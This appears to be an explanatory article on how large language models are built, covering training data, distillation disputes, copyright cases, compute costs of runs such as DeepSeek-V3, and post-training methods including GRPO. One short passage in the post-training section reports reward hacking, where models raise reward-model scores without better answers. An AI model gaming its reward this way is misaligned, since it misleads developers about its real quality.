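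The last step cuts the text into tokens and replaces each with a number. The program that does this, called a tokenizer, typically builds its vocabulary by starting from single bytes and repeatedly joining the most frequent adjacent pair, until it has perhaps 100,000 entries. Olmo 3's web text averages about four and a half bytes per token, but token counts from different tokenizers are only roughly comparable. Olmo 3's tokenizer derives from one that OpenAI released for public use, so a shared vocabulary does not show that anyone copied a model.

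### Text that models wrote

Developers run out of good text before they run out of computing power, and training on the same text repeatedly soon stops helping, so they use models to write more. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a model from the chip maker Nvidia that trained on 25 trillion tokens, about four times as many as Olmo 3. Nvidia had Qwen3, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, rewrite good but not outstanding web pages using five different sets of instructions, which produced 2.1 trillion new tokens. Qwen3 also tidied Wikipedia articles, improved Python programs and translated them into another programming language, while Microsoft's Phi-4 cleaned up web pages containing code.

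*Supernova* (2025) reports that an earlier version of Nvidia's web collection contained 6.3 trillion tokens, 1.9 trillion of them written by models. Rewriting doesn't always help. When Ettinger and colleagues tested five versions of Nvidia's rewritten text, only the one with added questions and answers did well enough to keep. The other four did worse than ordinary web text.

The Olmo team saved nearly all model-written text for a short second stage of 100 billion tokens, after the main training run. More than half of those tokens came from sources the team labels synthetic. They included 5.9 billion tokens of quiz questions that OpenAI's GPT-4o mini made from Reddit discussions, as well as reasoning traces from Google's Gemini and Alibaba's QwQ. Some existing datasets were written by Meta's Llama models and had restrictive licences, so the team made its own versions with Qwen3.

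The Olmo team converted its academic PDFs with olmOCR, a model that turns page images into text. Nathan Lambert, one of Olmo 3's developers, had this kind of tool in mind when he asked whether a model is distilled from GPT if GPT helped train its document converter. A good converter adds few words of its own, so 805 billion tokens of converted papers probably carry less of GPT's character than 5.9 billion tokens of GPT's quiz questions.

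Developers can also end up with a good deal of text written by a rival's model without ever querying that model, because they train on shared datasets. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes a model whose web data came mostly from Nvidia's collections. Its developers repeated the best and the synthetic portions and left out the medium-quality pages, so text that Alibaba's model had rewritten made up a larger share of the training data. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes training on an Nvidia dataset that Qwen3 and DeepSeek models had helped to write. Anyone who distributes a model trained on that dataset becomes subject to the Qwen and DeepSeek licences.

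Nvidia filtered quirks typical of particular models out of its training data. In the post-training data, it found that some teacher models occasionally wrote as though they spoke for a political entity, so it deleted answers containing phrases such as "our nation/party".

### Chatbot answers on the open web

Since late 2022 people have been pasting ChatGPT's answers into blogs, forums, product pages and homework sites, which web crawlers then collect. In December 2023, soon after xAI released its chatbot Grok, users saw it refuse a request on the grounds that it would break OpenAI's policies. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI engineer, explained that the web was full of ChatGPT's output and that xAI had picked some up by accident. This was plausible, but outsiders could not check it. Elon Musk later admitted that xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's technology, which shows that one company can acquire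 such text both through crawling and through distillation.

Cleaning does little to keep chatbot text out of the training data. Duplicate removal catches copies of the same answer but misses different answers written in the same style. A quality filter may even favour chatbot text, which is usually tidy and grammatical. This is especially likely if the filter was trained on chatbot conversations, as Olmo 3's was.

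Nobody knows exactly how much chatbot text a recent crawl contains. If chatbots had written one token in a thousand of Olmo 3's general web text, that would be 4.5 billion tokens, not far short of the number in the quiz questions the team had GPT-4o mini write. Chatbot text collected by accident could teach a model another company's stock phrases, refusals or even name, so investigators have to rule it out before treating such signs as proof of copying. It is much less likely to supply large numbers of worked solutions to difficult programming tasks, and pages that people post rarely include a closed model's hidden reasoning.

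According to Qubit's *Nyilvánosságra került, hogy egy Microsoft-vezető szerint az AI-modellek lopásra épülnek* (2026), some AI companies try to avoid the problem by seeking out books published before 2022.

### What the closed labs disclose

Developers of closed models publish very little about how they collect and clean their training data. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI declined to describe how it had built the dataset, citing competition and safety. Later system cards, which companies publish with new models, give a little more detail. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, listed public web pages, non-public data from third parties, work by paid contractors, conversations from users who had agreed to their use, and data that Anthropic generated itself. OpenAI's card for GPT-5, published that August, listed similar broad categories. Neither card gave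 a quantity for any source.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and the European Commission issued a template for it in July 2025. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. The template asks developers to name the large public datasets they used and the web domains they scraped most heavily. They must also disclose whether they trained on users' data and which models generated any synthetic text they trained on, which is the disclosure most relevant to distillation.

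The European Commission's template for public summaries of training content does not require a list of individual works or the recipe. Developers need to give the amount of text only in broad bands, one of which runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. Olmo 3's training mixture and a dataset five thousand times smaller would both fall in that band.

The public does not know how many tokens the leading closed models trained on, how much of the data came from each source, what share other models generated, or what the filters removed. Most Chinese developers of open-weight models do not publish their training data either. If a lab accuses one of them of training on its models' answers, outsiders cannot check the dataset to see whether the accusation is true.

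Lawsuits have revealed details about training data that companies did not volunteer. In The New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, a court filing unsealed in September 2026 disclosed that one OpenAI dataset, built from Common Crawl, held more than two million documents from nytimes.com, as Qubit reported. The datasets for one stage of training also contained at least 91,692 copies of articles by the Times and two other plaintiffs. An OpenAI representative testified that they did not know of any effort by the company to find or filter out paywalled text.

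### The fights over books, news and legal notes

Developers in the United States usually defend their use of copyrighted text as fair use, a rule that allows some copying without the owner's permission. Courts weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the work's market. Much depends on whether the use is "transformative", meaning that it does something new with the original.

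The most expensive case so far, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, depended on how Anthropic got its books. It bought and scanned some and downloaded more than seven million from pirate sites. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that training on books was "exceedingly transformative" and fair use, but that keeping pirated copies in a permanent central library was not (Sher Tremonte, *A $1.5 Billion Warning*, 2026). Alsup did not decide whether a company may pirate books solely to train on them, because Anthropic had kept its copies even after deciding not to use them for training.

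Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, and another judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026. The settlement covers more than 482,000 books at about $3,000 each, and authors or publishers have claimed about 91% of them, according to Associated Press' *Judge Approves a $1.5B Anthropic Settlement Over Books Used to Train Claude* (2026). Anthropic must destroy the pirated files, but no appeal court will review the ruling on training because the case was settled, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval* (2026). In June 2025 a different judge ruled for Meta in a similar case, *Kadrey v. Meta*, chiefly because the authors offered too little evidence that the training harmed their sales.

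On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit became the first federal appeals court to rule on fair use in AI training, and it ruled against the developer. ROSS Intelligence, a start-up, had trained a legal search engine using about 25,000 notes drawn from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal research service. Westlaw's editors write short summaries, called headnotes, of the legal points in court decisions. ROSS wanted to replace Westlaw, and it could have worked from the decisions themselves, which are free. The court wrote that "ease is not a justification for copying," as quoted in National Law Review's *First Federal Appellate Fair Use Ruling on AI Training*.

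The court also counted harm to a growing market in which publishers license text for AI training. But ROSS's product only found existing passages, and the judges expressly distinguished it from systems that write new text. ROSS intends to go to the Supreme Court, according to Legal 500's *Third Circuit Ruling In AI Copyright Lawsuit Rejects Fair Use Defense* (2026).

The New York Times case, which began in December 2023, raises the question that the Third Circuit left open. The publishers say OpenAI copied 10.8 million of their works, and both sides have asked the judge to decide without a trial. The judge had not ruled by early November (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). The Trump administration supports the AI companies. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, told the court that training was probably fair, but that it was probably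 not fair for ChatGPT to fetch web pages and reproduce them in its answers.

The publishers' best new evidence is what the companies' own employees wrote. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, called OpenAI's products "largely substitutive" for publishers' work, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Microsoft executives’ quotes on AI training threaten copyright defence*. Digiday's *Paywall violation ‘eviscerates’ fair use defense* reported that Microsoft recorded click-through rates to two newspapers' sites that were 83% to 93% lower from its Copilot chatbot than from its ordinary search engine. Lawyers who spoke to Digiday disagreed about whether this would decide the case.

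Courts elsewhere are also undecided. In July 2026 the Delhi High Court refused the news agency ANI temporary relief against OpenAI but rejected OpenAI's argument that Indian courts had no power over training on foreign servers, as Remfry & Sagar's *ANI v. OpenAI* (2026) explains. The case continues.

### The double-standard charge

When Anthropic accused three Chinese companies in February 2026 of using false accounts to train on Claude's answers, many people pointed to its own record. *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compared the accusation with Anthropic's settlement with authors and a dispute over scraping Reddit. OpenAI and Google had made similar complaints about distillation. For *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, Computer Weekly asked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google how the Chinese companies' conduct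 differed from their own use of other people's work. None had replied by publication.

The usual defence is that the labs read public text, while the distillers broke their terms of access. Anyone can request a public web page, but Claude's customers accept a contract, which the accused companies allegedly got round by hiding who they were. Lambert takes a version of this view, objecting to the means of access, such as tricking a model into revealing its reasoning. He says distillation itself is an industry standard that Nvidia's models and his own institute's rely on.

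This defends only the labs that kept to public text. Anthropic downloaded books from pirate sites. According to the publishers' filing, OpenAI's staff found a "hack" to get round the Times' paywall, and its president, Greg Brockman, answered "ah nice". Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that paywalled text needs a licence. He said he would have used Microsoft's rights to make OpenAI retrain its model if he had known it was training on such text, according to World Journal's *法院文件解封 AI「取代」媒體業 OpenAI、微軟認了*. If distillation is wrong because it gets round a barrier, the same objection applies to these cases.

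The labs have a better argument about the purpose of the copying. Anthropic told the US Copyright Office in 2023 that training on a work is fair partly because it does not prevent the sale of the original. By contrast, a rival that distils a coding model from Claude may intend to take Claude's customers, much as ROSS meant to take Westlaw's. The comparison is imperfect because copyright may not protect a model's answers at all, and publishers say they are losing readers to chatbots too.

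Anthropic has also argued, in a case brought by music publishers, that it could not license enough text to train a model "at any price". A distiller could argue something similar, because AI companies generally forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competing models. But the distiller has alternatives, just as ROSS had the court decisions. It can train on answers from open-weight models whose licences allow it, as Nvidia did, or pay people to write the examples.

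## The computing power and cost of pre-training

Once a developer has chosen its training text, it must run all of it through the model, which takes thousands of chips weeks. The cost depends mostly on how many weights the model uses for each token and how many tokens it processes.

### Predicting the next token

The training text itself contains the right answer to every next-token prediction, so nobody has to label it. The training software computes the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicted. Over $T$ tokens it is

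$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \ln p_\theta(\text{token}_i \mid \text{tokens before it})$$

A token that the model gave a probability of one half adds 0.69 to the sum, and one it gave 1% adds 4.6. The software uses the loss to work out whether a slightly higher or lower value of each weight would have improved the prediction. It moves all the weights a little in the better direction and goes on to the next batch of text. The loss never reaches zero, because text is never fully predictable, and nobody knows how low it can go.

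Labs rarely publish their losses, but Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, did so in November 2026 in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and OpenAI's newest models are below 0.8. OpenAI measured these on its internal program code, so they can't be compared with another lab's figures. Pachocki writes that OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems once the loss reached about 0.76. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a loss of 0.99 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 37%, and a loss of 0.76 means about 47%.

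### Models that use only some of their weights

In the simplest design, a model uses every weight to process every token. Many large models instead use a mixture of experts, a design that leaves most of the weights unused for each token. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes one such model in detail. The Chinese company DeepSeek released the model with open weights in December 2024.

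Most layers of DeepSeek-V3 contain 257 small networks, the "experts". One of them processes every token, and the model chooses 8 of the other 256 afresh for each token. It does this by scoring the experts. If $u$ is the list of numbers that represents the token at that layer, and $e_i$ is a list that belongs to expert $i$, the score is

$$s_i = \text{sigmoid}(u \cdot e_i)$$

where the sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The eight experts with the highest scores process the token, and the layer adds up their results, giving more weight to higher scores. Nobody assigns subjects to the experts. Any specialisation develops during training.

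Without correction, such a system can send nearly all the tokens to a few experts, and the rest learn little. To counter this, DeepSeek's software adds an adjustment to each expert's score when choosing among them. After every training step, it lowers the adjustment for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones.

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights and uses 37 billion of them, about 5.5%, to process any one token. Copying the model requires transferring all 671 billion, and serving it requires keeping them all in memory. The amount of computation needed to train it depends on the 37 billion used per token.

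### What DeepSeek-V3's final run cost

Each active weight takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes two operations. Working out how to correct the weights takes about twice as much arithmetic as making the prediction, so it adds four more. With $N$ active weights and $T$ tokens, the total is therefore about

$$C \approx 6NT$$

DeepSeek-V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so $C \approx 6 \times (37 \times 10^9) \times (14.8 \times 10^{12})$, or about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations. Pre-training took just under two months on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, a version of the H100 with slower connections that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. To estimate the cost, DeepSeek assumed that each chip rented for $2 an hour.

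| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extra training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The chip-hours are plausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies general formulas for training costs to a model of this size and arrives at about $2.9 \times 10^{24}$ operations and 2.5 million chip-hours, close to DeepSeek's own numbers. A second check uses the formula that Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use to turn operations into money:

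$$\text{cost} = \frac{C}{F \times u \times 3600} \times p$$

Here $F$ is the most operations a chip can do per second, $u$ is the share of that speed it reaches in practice, and $p$ is the price of a chip-hour. With Denain and Wu's value of $F$ for an H800 doing low-precision arithmetic, as DeepSeek's did, the reported pre-training cost implies that the chips reached about 23% of their top speed. Denain and Wu assume 15% to 35% for such runs.

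### The quarrel over $5.6 million

In January 2025 many investors took the figure as the price of matching an American lab, and Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day. DeepSeek had not made that claim. Its report states that the figure covers only the official training run and leaves out earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. The figure also assumes the chips were rented. Buying 2,048 of them would have cost tens of millions of dollars. It excludes staff costs and the cost of training R1, DeepSeek's reasoning model, whose abilities the company distilled into V3 during post-training.

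In a joint advisory on 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA also objected to the figure and accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models. They called the figure "misleading" because it omits "the true cost of the data acquired through extensive malicious distillation", according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). SecureWorld notes that the agencies used DeepSeek's own numbers to criticize the company and offered no independent accounting.

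The agencies are right that the sum contains no data costs. It covers only chip time, so it would exclude the cost of any data, whether DeepSeek had distilled it, bought it or crawled it from the web. It is harder to tell how much distilled data went into this run. Nearly all the American models that SecureWorld lists as DeepSeek's targets, including Claude 3.7, GPT-5 and Grok 4, came out after DeepSeek published its report in December 2024. Of those listed, only some versions of GPT-4 were available early enough. In 2025, in material accompanying a paper on R1 in *Nature*, DeepSeek said that it had not deliberately put OpenAI's output into V3's pre-training data, but that the web pages it had collected contained many answers from OpenAI's models.

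Adding the price of distilled answers would barely change the total. At late 2024 prices, 10 billion tokens of GPT-4o output cost about $100,000, less than 2% of $5.6 million. "True cost" presumably refers to the larger sum OpenAI spent to build a model that could write those answers. Counting that spending is fair when estimating what it would cost to match V3 without American models to learn from. But there is no way to determine what share of it to charge to DeepSeek, which also drew on published research that others had paid for.

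### Other models, up to late 2026

A few developers publish enough information for the same calculation. The Chinese companies Moonshot AI and Z.ai gave the figures for their models Kimi K2 and GLM-5. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, includes the figures for Apertus, a Swiss public model that uses all its weights to process every token.

| Model | Total weights | Active weights | Training tokens | Operations ($6NT$) |
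|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ |
| Kimi K2 (July 2025) | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | $3.0 \times 10^{24}$ |
| Apertus-70B (September 2025) | 70 billion | 70 billion | 15 trillion | $6.3 \times 10^{24}$ |
| GLM-5 (February 2026) | 744 billion | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | $6.8 \times 10^{24}$ |

Kimi K2 has fourteen times as many weights as Apertus but needed about half the arithmetic to train. Training Apertus took about 6 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H200s, more than twice DeepSeek-V3's total.

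The formula covers only pre-training, so it can be misleading when a developer uses a lot of computing power on later training. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss has about 5 billion active weights, a seventh as many as DeepSeek-V3, but training it took 2.1 million chip-hours, three quarters as many as DeepSeek-V3 took. OpenAI did not publish the number of training tokens. It may have used far more text than DeepSeek, or much of the time may have gone into reinforcement learning.

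Developers also reuse one pre-training run for several releases. In August 2025, DeepSeek built V3.1 by training the V3 base on another 840 billion tokens, which by the formula took about 6% as much computing as the original run. DeepSeek put the cost of the further training that produced R1 at $294,000. Z.ai built GLM-5.4, released in November 2026, on an existing model with 750 billion weights, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* in The Business Times. Its next flagship, GLM-5.5, is to have roughly 3 trillion. If GLM-5.5 used the same share of its weights on each token as GLM-5 and trained on as much text, the run would take about four times as much computing. Moonshot credits the gains of its latest model, Kimi K3, to original changes in the architecture.

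Far less is public about American models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer than $10^{26}$ operations, many of them far fewer, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. California's SB 53 counts a model as a frontier model if its training used more than $10^{26}$ operations. That threshold is about 30 times the computing used to pre-train DeepSeek-V3. At DeepSeek's prices and efficiency, a run of that size would cost about $160 million.

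Kaplan gave an upper limit for most models but no figure for any single one, and the exceptions are probably the largest models. His statement is consistent with an earlier one from Anthropic, quoted by Willison (2025). Anthropic said that training Claude 3.7 Sonnet had taken fewer than $10^{26}$ operations, at a cost in the low tens of millions of dollars, and that it expected its later models to be much larger.

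OpenAI also scaled back pre-training for a time, using less computing for GPT-5 than for its predecessor, GPT-4.5, according to estimates by the research group Epoch AI reported in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* Each earlier generation had used about a hundred times as much computing as the last, and on that trend GPT-5 would have needed $10^{27}$ operations. Josh You, an Epoch analyst, estimated that such a run would take at least 200,000 chips. OpenAI would probably have had to use about half of its chips for three months, when it also needed them to serve customers and run experiments.

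Reinforcement learning had also emerged as a cheaper way to improve models. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that the loss describes only the raw model and does not depend on reinforcement learning. According to IT之家's account of his figures, OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all had losses between 0.902 and 0.904, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149, respectively, on an index that combines many capability tests. GPT-4.5, which came from a much larger run, had a clearly better loss of 0.876 but scored only 137. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.

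For about two years, a rival with a base model nearly as good as the leaders' could still have been well behind, because the difference lay in post-training. That has begun to change. Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads OpenAI's chart as showing little pre-training progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart, and a large improvement since GPT-5.3. He notes that OpenAI changed its tokenizer in that period, which may distort the comparison. Pachocki attributes the steep gains of 2026 mostly to long-term investment in research and computing.

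### The rest of the development bill

Before the final run, researchers train many small models to compare ideas, as the Olmo team did to choose its mixture of text. In an ablation experiment, they remove or change one feature and train again to see how much it mattered. Ideas that work at a small scale can fail at a larger one, so researchers test the promising ones in larger, more expensive runs. Some large runs produce models that the company never releases. In others, the loss suddenly jumps and the team has to return to an earlier saved copy of the model. DeepSeek reported that this never happened with V3, so its $5.6 million figure includes no training time lost to such failures.

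Denain and Wu estimated what share of research computing spending goes to final runs. For MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies that listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, they took total spending from the listing documents, estimated the computing operations used to train each released model, and converted those to dollars with the formula above. For OpenAI, they relied on an earlier Epoch estimate.

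| Company | Period | Spending on research computing | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The estimates have wide margins of error. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training may have cost anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models the share falls to about 12%, but that figure is too low because the research spending still includes work on them. The shares are also based on spending rather than computation. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation.

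If DeepSeek's final run used between a tenth and a quarter of its research computing, as at these companies, V3 would have cost roughly $25 million to $60 million in chip time, excluding staff pay. DeepSeek does not publish accounts that would show the actual figure.

Developers also pay for staff and other expenses. Epoch AI breaks down the spending of the same two Chinese companies and of Anthropic. Z.ai spent $312 million in the first half of 2025, including $183 million on research computing and $72 million on staff. Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion in 2025, with $4.1 billion for research computing, $2.7 billion for serving customers and $2.9 billion for staff and everything else. The Anthropic figures come from press reports and are less certain.

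Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing shows that it spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this went on training, research and the company's own use of Claude. A $10^{26}$-operation run at DeepSeek's prices would cost less than 3% of that $5.93 billion. The comparison is rough, because Anthropic released several models in the period and reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently than pre-training, but even ten such runs would account for less than 30%. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continued when Anthropic postponed its next flagship's pre-training from November to January.

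A company that trails the leaders can skip some of the exploratory research. Denain and Wu say it can do this by reading publications, hearing rumours, studying how a rival's model behaves, training on that model's answers, or simply learning that something is possible. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares this to a cyclist riding in another's slipstream, and counts distillation as only one form of it. If the idea is right, followers should put a larger share of their research computing into final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction and Z.ai does not, but Denain and Wu conclude that three companies are too few to test it.

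### What a thief saves and a distiller still pays

Someone who steals a finished model's weights avoids the cost of the final training run and of all the experiments behind it. For a leading closed model, the experiments cost much more than the final run. To build a successor, though, the thief would still have to pay for much of that experimentation.

A distiller has no such shortcut. The formula $6NT$ does not depend on who wrote the text, so a token from Claude takes as much computing to train on as a token from Wikipedia. Distilled answers also could not replace the pre-training text. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude to suspected distillation, according to The Business Times. If each answer had been 2,000 tokens long and one company had collected them all, it would have had nearly 400 billion tokens, less than 3% of what DeepSeek-V3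 was pre-trained on. A company that wants its own base model has to find the remaining trillions of tokens and the chips to train on them. Moonshot rents its computing and prefers suppliers abroad, which leaves it exposed to the US rule of November 2026 restricting Chinese companies' use of American chips in overseas data centres.

The distiller can avoid most of the cost of pre-training by starting from an open-weight model. *Buy versus Build an LLM* describes a legitimate example, Llama-SEA-LION, a model for Southeast Asian languages. Its developers started with a 70-billion-weight model that Meta had already trained, and trained it on another 200 billion tokens and then on nearly 17 million example requests and answers. This took about 76,000 chip-hours, or roughly $150,000 at DeepSeek's rate. DeepSeek-V3's pre-training took 35 times as many chip-hours.

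A distiller that starts from an open-weight base model also inherits its limits. This mattered little while the leading labs' pre-training was not improving, and a good open-weight base with good post-training could come close to their models. If the closed labs' pre-training losses keep falling as they did in 2026 and the open-weight developers' do not, a distiller will have to use post-training to close a growing gap or pay for a larger pre-training run of its own.

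## How post-training turns a raw model into a product

A raw model given a bug report may continue it with another bug report or typical forum replies, because pre-training never rewarded it for fixing the bug.

The closed labs keep their post-training recipes secret, but several developers of open-weight models publish theirs, and by 2026 the published recipes had much in common. According to *GLM-5* (2026), Z.ai first fine-tunes its model on example answers, then applies reinforcement learning to reasoning problems, to tasks that need tools and to general conversation. It finishes with in-house distillation to restore skills the model lost in earlier stages. Ettinger and colleagues used a shorter sequence for Olmo 3, with a stage of preference training in the middle. Post-training took about 9 of the 56 days they needed to train and test the larger Olmo 3 model. They ran each stage several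 times with different settings, because theory gives little help in choosing them.

### Imitating good answers

Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss as pre-training, but usually computes it only on the answer in each example, not the request. The answers often include a full reasoning trace. Olmo 3's fine-tuning set held about 2.25 million examples. Lambert puts it at 20 billion tokens, less than half a percent of the text the model had already been trained on.

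Other models wrote most of these answers. The Olmo team took requests from public collections and had Alibaba's QwQ and DeepSeek's R1 answer many of them. The team ran the programs the models wrote and dropped those that failed their tests. It also removed reasoning that was cut off, answers that mentioned another developer, and traces with many Chinese characters or Chinese political values.

Developers often generate several answers to each request and keep only the ones that score well, a method called rejection sampling. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes using it at large scale to collect examples in which the model alternates between reasoning and action. Z.ai keeps some mistakes in such examples but leaves them out of the loss, so that the model learns to recover from an error without learning to make it.

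The choice of teacher model can affect how long a model keeps improving in training. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes how Nvidia had Moonshot's Kimi K3 rewrite the answers to its mathematics and science problems and deleted any answer shorter than 5,000 tokens. An earlier Nvidia model had stopped improving after one training pass through DeepSeek V4 Pro's answers, but the new one kept improving over several passes through Kimi K3's. Nvidia suspects this is because Kimi K3's answers contain more reasoning in fewer words.

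The training itself is cheap. The Olmo team tried four settings on 256 chips each for 36 hours, which is about 37,000 chip-hours, or $74,000 at $2 an hour. Generating the training examples takes far more computing. Lambert says the project generated its synthetic data using millions of chip-hours on Frontier, a US government supercomputer, and donated cloud computing.

Imitation also stops helping at some point. When Ettinger and colleagues fine-tuned their model further on reasoning traces from Alibaba's Qwen3, it got worse.

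### Learning from pairs of answers

The team got more out of Qwen3 by pairing its answers with bad ones. It built 200,000 pairs, each with one answer from a Qwen3 model with 32 billion weights and one from a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion, and trained Olmo 3 to prefer the larger model's answer. The method, direct preference optimization, minimises

$$L = -\ln \text{sigmoid}\left(\beta\left[\ln\frac{p_\theta(y_c)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_c)} - \ln\frac{p_\theta(y_r)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_r)}\right]\right)$$

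where $y_c$ is the better answer, $y_r$ is the worse one, $p_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, and $\beta$ is a constant. At the start both fractions equal 1 and the loss is 0.69. It falls as the model becomes more likely than the frozen copy to write the better answer, or less likely to write the worse one.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, an older method, suits qualities that no test can check, such as tone. People compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. The main model then writes answers, and training adjusts it towards those that the reward model scores highly. Many developers now use a general language model for some or all of the judging.

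A model can learn to get higher scores from its reward model without writing better answers. In *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), Nvidia reports that this became more common as its models grew more capable than the reward models grading them, so it built a reward model from Ultra itself. Z.ai combines fixed rules with two kinds of reward model. It also uses answers by human experts as examples of style, because training only on model-written text tends to make answers wordy and formulaic.

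### Reinforcement learning on answers a program can check

For mathematics and programming, a program can check the result. Suppose the model tries to fix a bug and the tests pass. The result does not tell the training software which weights to change. But the software can compute how to change every weight so that the model becomes more likely to write what it just wrote. The policy-gradient method does this in proportion to the score ("policy" is the field's word for whatever chooses the actions, here the model). For a question $q$, the average reward rises fastest in the direction

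$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{o \sim p_\theta}\left[(r(o) - b)\,\nabla \ln p_\theta(o \mid q)\right]$$

where $o$ is an attempt that the model writes, $r(o)$ is its score and $b$ is a baseline, usually an estimate of the model's average score on that question. Attempts that beat the baseline become more likely, and the others become less likely.

An earlier algorithm, proximal policy optimization, estimates the baseline with an extra network that is typically as large as the model itself. In *DeepSeekMath* (2024), DeepSeek introduced group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which needs no extra network. The model answers the same question $G$ times, and each attempt's "advantage" is its score compared with the rest of the group:

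$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

where $r_i$ is the score of attempt $i$, $\bar{r}$ is the group's average score and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of its scores.

The software then adjusts the weights to maximise the following quantity, as the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives it:

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \min\left(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\right) - \lambda D$$

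Here $\rho_i$ is the probability of attempt $i$ under the updated model divided by its probability when the model wrote it. The clip function holds $\rho_i$ between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. $D$ measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for drifting.

Suppose the model tries to fix a bug four times and only the first attempt passes. The scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The first attempt has an advantage of $0.75/0.433 = 1.73$, and each failure has an advantage of $-0.58$. Before any update, every $\rho_i$ is 1, so the sum is zero.

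Suppose an update makes the successful attempt 30% more likely and each failure 10% less likely. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the success counts as only 20% more likely and contributes $1.2 \times 1.73 = 2.08$. The failures contribute $3 \times 0.9 \times (-0.58) = -1.56$. The average over the four attempts rises from 0 to 0.13, ignoring the penalty. Making the success even more likely would add nothing to its contribution, so one lucky attempt cannot change the model too much.

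If all four attempts pass or all four fail, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from them. Developers therefore look for questions that the model sometimes gets right. The Olmo team had the smaller model try each question eight times and removed those it solved more than five times. Z.ai kept problems that stronger models, such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, could solve but that its previous model rarely or never solved.

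DeepSeek used GRPO to train R1, its reasoning model of January 2025, and other developers soon adapted the method. Z.ai and the Olmo team dropped the penalty for drifting from the original model. The Olmo team also stopped dividing the advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards, a step that favours hard questions. With the division, a single success in 16 attempts has an advantage of 3.87, more than twice that of a single success in four. Without it, the two advantages are 0.94 and 0.75.

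GRPO needs many attempts at each question because it scores each attempt only against the others, as Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. Z.ai used 32 attempts per question for reasoning problems and Nvidia used 16. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that, in the limit, GRPO does as well as a method with an exact measure of the model's current ability.

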